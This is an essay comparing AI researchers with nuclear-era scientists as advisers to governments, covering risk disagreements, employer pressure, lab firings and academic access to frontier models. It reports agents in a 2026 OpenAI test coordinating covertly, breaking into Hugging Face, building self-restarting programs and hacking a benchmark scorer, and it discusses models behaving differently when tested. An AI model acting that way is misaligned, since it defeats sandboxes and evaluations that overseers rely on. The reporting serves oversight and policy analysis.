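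Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, who hosts the lectures, also gave a stark warning there. The same month, Bengio told an interviewer that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026).

LeCun has "zero concerns" about AI wiping out humanity. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule people. He also said that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge.

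Christiano and LeCun disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both accept that AI can do original work in at least one demanding field, mathematics. Christiano cites hundreds of new mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, and he takes them as a sign of what is coming in other fields. LeCun treats mathematics as an exception and thinks other fields will need a different kind of AI. Events should eventually show whose forecast is right, though perhaps too late for a government that has to decide now.

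Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", disagree with Christiano about where harm comes from. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not while a company develops it. That would give individuals, organisations and governments many chances to step in. Their claim is causal too, and it can be tested against cases.

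Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, is harder to classify. In his letter opening The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), he grants that the field has "real problems to solve" but calls fear-mongering an old tactic for gaining publicity or swaying investors and politicians. He mainly questions why people sound the alarm, and knowing their motives would not establish how large the risk is.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford has taken a middle position. She opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, then helped lead an expert group advising the state's governor. The group's 2025 report recommended more openness from developers and independent assessment of their models. Her record suggests that people can oppose a particular safety law and still want outsiders to check companies' claims.

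### Shared values, in broad terms

None of these researchers thinks that human extinction would be acceptable. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The paper also cites a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, in which 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

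These principles, such as "AI should benefit people", are too broad to guide decisions like whether a minister should delay a model. Nuclear arms controllers shared a more specific principle, that armed forces now existed mainly to avert war, and they used it to decide which weapons to worry about.

Researchers' values conflict when two good things compete. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed wanted advanced models to be open source, which lets outsiders study them but makes them hard to withdraw if they prove dangerous. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Christiano, by contrast, says he would accept a considerable delay to prevent an AI takeover, because it would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

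Deciding how to act before the evidence is in also depends partly on values. Two researchers could agree on every probability and still give a minister opposite advice, because one thinks a small chance of catastrophe justifies a costly precaution and the other wants proof first.

### What would count as evidence?

Researchers have shared standards for ordinary machine learning. They can run each other's code and compare scores on the same benchmark. These standards are less useful for judging the dangers of systems that do not exist yet.

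Researchers disagree even about whether surveys should ask for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as having special insight into the future and concealed how uncertain and varied their views were. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy always depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to have them in the open. She adds that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result is unlikely to have come from worried researchers responding at a higher rate. She also criticises the lower response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Grace is right that her method held up well against bias. The survey is therefore a good measure of what researchers believed in 2023, though their guesses may still be wrong.

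Some of this checking works. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as though it were the probability of the scenario itself. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. Haas would expect an epistemic community to behave like this, although the correction concerned the meaning of a question and left the forecast as uncertain as before.

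AI researchers don't even have an agreed scale for the size of a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from research, policy and industry to spread 100 points across five levels of severity. It raised the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss to $100 billion, but "severe" stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither level. Although the gap would be easy to fix, nuclear scientists such as Bethe and Teller already shared a unit, the kiloton, for the size of an explosion.

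Direct tests of models ought to be better evidence than opinion, but researchers can also disagree about what the results show. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's claim that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. If he is right, a worried researcher can attribute a good result to that adjustment, while a sceptic can take it at face value. Scientists using seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests did not have this problem, because a nearby seismometer does not change how an explosion behaves.

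### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The Batch reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that restarted themselves after deletion. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes two technical reports that OpenAI published on the attack. These reports gave researchers a common account to argue over.

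Researchers drew very different lessons from the incidents. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the events of recent months were roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He argued that the agents did what OpenAI asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other issues, but also reports that worried researchers were calling for a slowdown.

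The attack also strengthened the case for open models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. The US government had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, which the Platformer article describes as mostly a lobbying effort. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* also describes the episode as a failure of closed models. Researchers disagreed about whether the attack was a reason to restrict powerful models or to share them.

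The incidents did narrow one disagreement. LeCun says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. LeCun is talking about containing agents and Christiano about preventing theft, but both think the leading companies have poor security, and they can agree on this without changing their forecasts of superintelligence.

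### One rule and the beliefs behind it

A policy enterprise is the last part of Haas's definition, and it is where general agreement breaks down. The Pew Research Center found that AI experts and the American public both wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan and colleagues note. A particular rule shows how little that settles. Suppose a government forbids any training run above a set amount of compute until outside experts have carried out tests. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the testers would have to examine the developer's previous model, its security and its plans. The case for such a rule depends on five beliefs:

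1. *A more capable model could cause a catastrophe soon enough to justify a delay.* Christiano, Hinton and Bengio are worried enough to take this seriously. LeCun rejects it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would say that it depends heavily on the speed of progress.

2. *The size of a training run is a good guide to the danger.* LeCun thinks that real understanding of the world needs a new kind of AI, so he has little reason to fear a larger version of the current one. In the survey of 475 AI society members, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though they answered before the models of 2026 appeared. Christiano's position raises a different difficulty. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, and better algorithms could let a company build a dangerous model with a run below the limit.

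3. *The danger begins before release.* Narayanan and Kapoor deny this, since they locate risk in deployment. The attack on Hugging Face counts against them, because the agents ran on unreleased models. They could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them a way to reach other people's computers.

4. *Outside testers would find the problem.* Test-aware models make this doubtful, and the doubt comes from Christiano, who is among the most alarmed. LeCun has more faith in engineering. He says that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so someone who shares his view could accept tests before release and still oppose them before training.

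5. *A government could enforce the rule at a bearable cost.* Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants companies to pause frontier training altogether. On the same panel, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. A rule for only the very largest runs would need less monitoring than a ban, but inspectors would still have to know who was training what.

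Anyone who rejects one of these beliefs has a reason to oppose the rule, and Christiano has grounds to doubt two of them. He might still support the rule as better than nothing, just as some advocates of disarmament settled for arms control. A minister who asked seven famous researchers about the rule would therefore hear several incompatible accounts of the problem, even from those who agreed on whether to support it.

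### How much agreement is enough?

Nuclear scientists never agreed on everything, and Adler describes the arms controllers as a coalition of factions. But their disagreements were narrower than those among AI researchers, and they had better ways to resolve them. They got further on missile defence, where most of them agreed, than on the test ban. Even in the test-ban dispute, a calculation led Bethe to concede a point that hurt his own case.

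By that standard, AI researchers do not agree enough to advise governments as one community on limits to training. The lack of a result that either side would have to accept is a bigger obstacle than the number of dissenters, so a shift of a few percentage points in the next survey would not change this conclusion.

AI researchers are closer to agreement on containing agents. A researcher can want strict controls on an agent's access to outside computers because the agent may develop dangerous goals, or because its developer's software is full of security holes. Both reasons support requiring independent security checks before such an agent gets that access. Researchers can support this rule without believing in an AI takeover, and it addresses a failure that has already happened.

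The disagreement about containment also produces a testable prediction, which most of the wider dispute does not. If LeCun is right, agents should stop escaping once competent engineers have built and checked the sandboxes. If agents keep escaping from well-built sandboxes as models improve, his explanation is wrong. If they stay inside, those who fear a takeover will lose some of their best recent evidence, although they could still argue that a more capable system would find a way out.

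## How does working for competing firms affect what AI researchers can say?

Employees of AI companies will be the first to know whether agents still escape from well-built sandboxes, because they run the tests and read the logs. But their income comes from the companies they would be judging. The scientists who designed nuclear weapons depended on the state, which could also punish people for unwelcome advice.

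| | Weapons physicist, 1950s | AI researcher at a leading company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A state-funded laboratory | A company with several close rivals |
| Money at stake | A salary | A salary, plus shares that are worth more if the company succeeds |
| Limits on speech | A security clearance and secrecy law, with prison for serious breaches | Confidentiality terms, with dismissal or a lawsuit for breaches |
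| Who can check the work | Cleared scientists at a second laboratory and on government panels | Colleagues, and any outsiders the company admits |
| Usual route to officials | Advisory committees and testimony | The company's executives and policy staff |

### Oppenheimer's clearance

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the effort anyway. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and a false story he had told security officers, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

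A three-man board heard the case for almost four weeks in the spring of 1954. Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission, under Lewis Strauss, agreed four to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

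Von Hippel ties the end of Oppenheimer's advisory career to his advice on the hydrogen bomb. This account leaves out the false story that Oppenheimer admitted telling. But the Atomic Energy Commission had known about most of his past when it cleared him in 1947, so the old charges alone do not explain why it later revoked his clearance. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the revocation because the process had been unfair.

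Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study and could still lecture on whatever he liked, but he lost access to secret documents, so he could no longer usefully advise on secret weapons. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had more room to dissent when they published their criticism of missile defence in 1968. Bethe was a professor at Cornell and Garwin worked for IBM, so neither depended on a weapons laboratory for his income.

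### Shares and confidentiality terms

An AI company can put pressure on its researchers through their money as well as their access. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

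Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to it. If he is right, the effect on science differs from that of classification, because a security officer is supposed to remove facts that would help an enemy, while a communications department may object to a conclusion for being embarrassing.

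Officials abused secrecy for that purpose too. Von Hippel writes that when fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, the US government kept it secret. The world learned of the danger from the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, whom the US government could not silence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

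OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

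The researchers each gave a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given access to the email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she still had access when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

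All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's new Astra models were harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their work.

OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. The researchers write that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". People can break such policies in good faith, and companies can enforce them selectively. Either way, the colleagues who remain do not know which conversations with outside experts could get them fired.

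Oppenheimer at least received written charges, a hearing and a lawyer, although the FBI was listening to his lawyer's conversations. Private employers in the United States can usually dismiss people without any of these. But Oppenheimer had only one government to advise, while the three AI researchers could publish their side within days and look for work at a rival company or a non-profit.

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

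### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken a law, so it does little for an AI researcher who has seen something dangerous but legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

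The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to notice a problem. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to journalists or to independent evaluators like METR. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

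At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of serious dangers from AI even where the conduct broke no law. Nuclear industry workers have had their own federal whistleblower law since 1978. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

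None of these laws would clearly have covered what Korbak says he did. He was explaining an incident to outside experts whom OpenAI had invited in, not reporting the company to a regulator. Much of the exchange a scientific community depends on looks more like this kind of explanation than like whistleblowing.

### A letter that employers could sign

Researchers can speak much more freely about the industry as a whole. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies that build frontier models. By the next day there were more than 1,200, including senior executives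 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Korbak and his co-authors count 394 signatories at OpenAI. These employees took little risk, because their employer agreed with them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company accepted that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but left open when anyone should do so.

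The request went to Washington because their employers compete with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. An employee who persuades only one company to wait may give its rivals the lead.

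The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies, but it does little to show that staff can tell a government something their employer would rather hide, such as that a particular model is not ready. Officials need such disclosures more than they need general statements of concern, and the October dismissals probably made them rarer.

### Scarce talent as bargaining power

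In 2020, Belfield was more hopeful about employees' power. He argued that AI researchers can bargain because they are hard to replace and a company loses a great deal if it ignores them. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Newly qualified specialists were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

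Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, confidentiality agreements kept people quiet even after they left their jobs, and universities were training more specialists. A larger community that no longer met at the same few conferences might be less united.

OpenAI's employees used this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Three board members who had focused on AGI safety then lost their seats. Belfield was right that staff could overrule a company's leaders. But many of these employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on OpenAI's survival, and their victory weakened the company's safety oversight.

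Companies were still competing hard for senior people in January 2026, when three members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team left to return to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). This competition makes a threat to resign credible, but a resignation has less effect on what the industry does, because the person who leaves usually does similar work for a competitor.

Military contracts show the same difficulty. The 2018 protest at Google succeeded against one company. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Anthropic had already refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees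 sign open letter urging limits*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

AI may now be reducing the value of the researchers' labour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported how its agents performed on research tasks that staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the salaries Belfield quoted, though the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower.

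These figures don't yet refute Belfield's argument. An agent that fails at more than half of its short tasks still needs someone to choose the tasks and catch the failures, and losing a researcher who directs many agents may hurt a company more than losing a researcher did before. Junior staff are more vulnerable because much of their work consists of short, well-defined tasks. If the success rate keeps rising at this pace, a mass resignation in a few years could harm a company much less than it would have in 2023.

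Automation may also mean that fewer people watch training runs, where they might notice something alarming and tell somebody outside the company. Monitoring is already the task OpenAI's agents do best.

### Checking a rival's work

The American government owned two competing weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and could order either one to show its work to the other or to a panel of outsiders with security clearances. AI companies have no common owner who could order this, so any such sharing has to be voluntary.

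Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models once. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on some of the other's released models, and both published their findings. A plan to do this again failed in 2026. Rivals have reasons to be wary of such an arrangement. To be most useful, the tests would have to cover unreleased models, which would show a competitor what was coming. The results would also be awkward to publish, since customers could take criticism for marketing and praise for a favour the other company would return.

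Researchers at different companies still cooperate on methods. Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a position paper, with authors from several companies, on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to spot bad intentions. At OpenAI, Balesni was trying to get companies to commit to keeping it readable. The letter describes this as work that "can only succeed through extensive communication with external parties". A company that treats such communication as a security problem makes peer review harder, even when nobody wants to hide a result.

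### Is safety advice from companies "regulatory capture"?

Regulatory capture originally meant an industry gaining control of the agency that was supposed to regulate it. Critics of AI companies apply the term to companies that use safety rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the accusation after Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers in November 2026.

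Regulation can favor large AI companies over small ones. Testing, paperwork and security cost roughly the same whether a company has ten thousand customers or a billion, so they are a greater burden on a small one. A company that is ahead may also gain from a rule that slows everyone down. People who warn officials about the dangers of AI often own shares whose value depends on what those officials decide.

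Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had backed a California law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups, at least for that law, but a large company with open models may still fear that its rivals want rules written around closed models.

A second reply is that a self-interested warning can still be true. Teller had an interest in more nuclear tests because he had helped found a laboratory that depended on them, but Eisenhower's officials still had to find out whether the Soviet Union could hide an explosion. They could ask Bethe, who did not share that interest and could check the physics.

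The charge is therefore weaker when a company's researchers report a fact that other experts can check, because the motive then matters much less. When the company recommends a particular licence or threshold, though, officials should assume that the details suit it.

### The cryptography disclosure

AI companies reported a fact of that kind to the US government in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government before announcing the findings in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

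According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the private conversations had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

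VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had complied and that Google's research was almost at a standstill from November. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

This is the clearest case so far of company researchers exercising technical authority. Officials received unwelcome news, believed it and, on 2 December, publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. They could act on the claim because it was mathematical and the NSA employs people who can judge it. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses. Nobody can check a warning about an AI takeover in the same way, and there is no equivalent body to receive one.

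The researchers gave up some scientific openness to gain this hearing. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so cryptographers elsewhere cannot repeat the work. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who also co-founded an encryption company, accepts that researchers need to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

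The two companies cite Goldwasser in their statement, although Reuters reports that they had themselves stopped. Her argument is strongest if a rival state is likely to find the same weaknesses on its own, because a pause would then only delay defenders. If the rival is more likely to steal them, the NSA has a point, because a pause would leave less to steal. Two American companies found weaknesses independently within months, which supports her argument, but both have far more compute than most laboratories that might follow them.

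The Reuters sources said the NSA is also considering permanent rules. These might require people in the AI industry to get a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and might give the agency the first look at any important finding. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and its attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. Altman seems content with the idea of official control. He called access to such work "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

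A security clearance could give a researcher a more direct route to officials than the company's policy staff provide. But the government could also revoke the clearance, as it did Oppenheimer's. A cryptographer who lost a clearance would lose access to the evidence, as Oppenheimer did, and might well lose the job too.

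## What have academic researchers lost by losing access to frontier models?

Academic AI researchers lost access to the frontier because the work outgrew their budgets and companies stopped publishing the details. Most never held a clearance that a government could revoke. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current boom in neural networks, on two gaming graphics cards. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Models tend to be chosen for setting records or attracting many citations, so the list leaves out most academic work, but it includes the models that worry governments.

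Developers released only four of those 95 models with open-source training code, and 80 with no training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training.

### Six layers of access

Access ranges from a chat window to the complete records of a training run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much of a model's internal workings an evaluator can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code and logs. The table draws on both but divides access more finely.

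| Layer | What a researcher can check with it | What the researcher still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: questions in, answers out | Whether the released product behaves in a given way | How likely rare behaviour is, and whether safeguards hide an ability |
| Deeper interface: word probabilities, extra training, safety filters off | How probable a given answer is, and whether the model can do what it normally refuses to do | Most of the internal computation behind an answer |
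| Weights | Which internal patterns go with a behaviour, and whether altering them changes it | Why training produced those patterns |
| Training data and logs | Whether the model had already seen the test answers, and what its agents did in an incident | Whether different training would have prevented a failure |
| Unreleased models | What a model can do before anyone outside the company relies on it | Models the company does not mention |
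| Compute for replication | Whether changing one step in training removes a behaviour | Results at a scale the researcher cannot afford |

Public interfaces make it hard to study a model's rare or hidden behaviours. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who can only ask questions would need several hundred thousand attempts to estimate that rate, and most services limit how many questions a user can send. Some deeper interfaces show the probability the model gives to each successive word, which lets the researcher calculate the rate directly. Asking questions is also an unreliable way to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger, because the tester has to guess the trigger.

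Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

Companies have reasons to limit access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies could control most of these risks, for example by letting researchers study a model remotely while it stays on the company's servers. For now, each developer decides how much access to give, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access beyond the black box as "currently highly limited".

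### The compute gap

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Some universities have much more. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, has an AI supercomputer with 264 Nvidia H200 chips. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip of similar speed. That is more than 6,000 times the capacity of Utah's supercomputer.

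The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Four H100s running constantly at full speed would need about 4,000 years to do that much work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, converts operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

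An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that and cost $2 an hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs $700 million. The assumptions are rough, but the result is consistent with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

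Even a university with that much money could not catch up by repeating one training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so outsiders also lack what the company learned from failed attempts about what works.

Many academic researchers have moved to companies that have the chips. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found unusually little collaboration between universities and companies in AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025.

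The drain of researchers into industry may have levelled off, however. Stanford HAI reports that about 63 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, and 32 per cent into academia. But the number of new PhDs had grown by 22 per cent since 2022, and academia accounted for all of that growth. Universities therefore still have people who could study frontier models, at least at junior level.

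### What public compute can buy

The US government's main response to the compute gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since 2024. It gives researchers supercomputer time, data, models and training. By Allen and Taufer's count, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

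*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six computing resources were equal to about 5,000 H100s. The computing time set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Training Grok 4 took more than 150 times that amount. The Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5 per cent of the pilot's capacity and was due to retire in October 2024. NAIRR has since added machines, so the current total could be quite different.

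In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego (Bruch 2026). The money will pay for coordinating the machines and helping people use them, not for buying chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or roughly $35 million every six hours.

NAIRR's projects show that modest compute can produce useful safety research, though NAIRR was never meant to train a frontier model. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found a new security risk. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, is building tools for researchers to examine the internal computations of large language models. Both kinds of work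 need a model that researchers can inspect or retrain, and more public chips would not give them access to a closed model's weights.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's staff are not academics, but their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn when a company lets them in. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to work with:

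- about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning
- roughly $400,000 worth of free AI use to analyse this material
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's most important finding was that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flags" that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer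 to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not installed.

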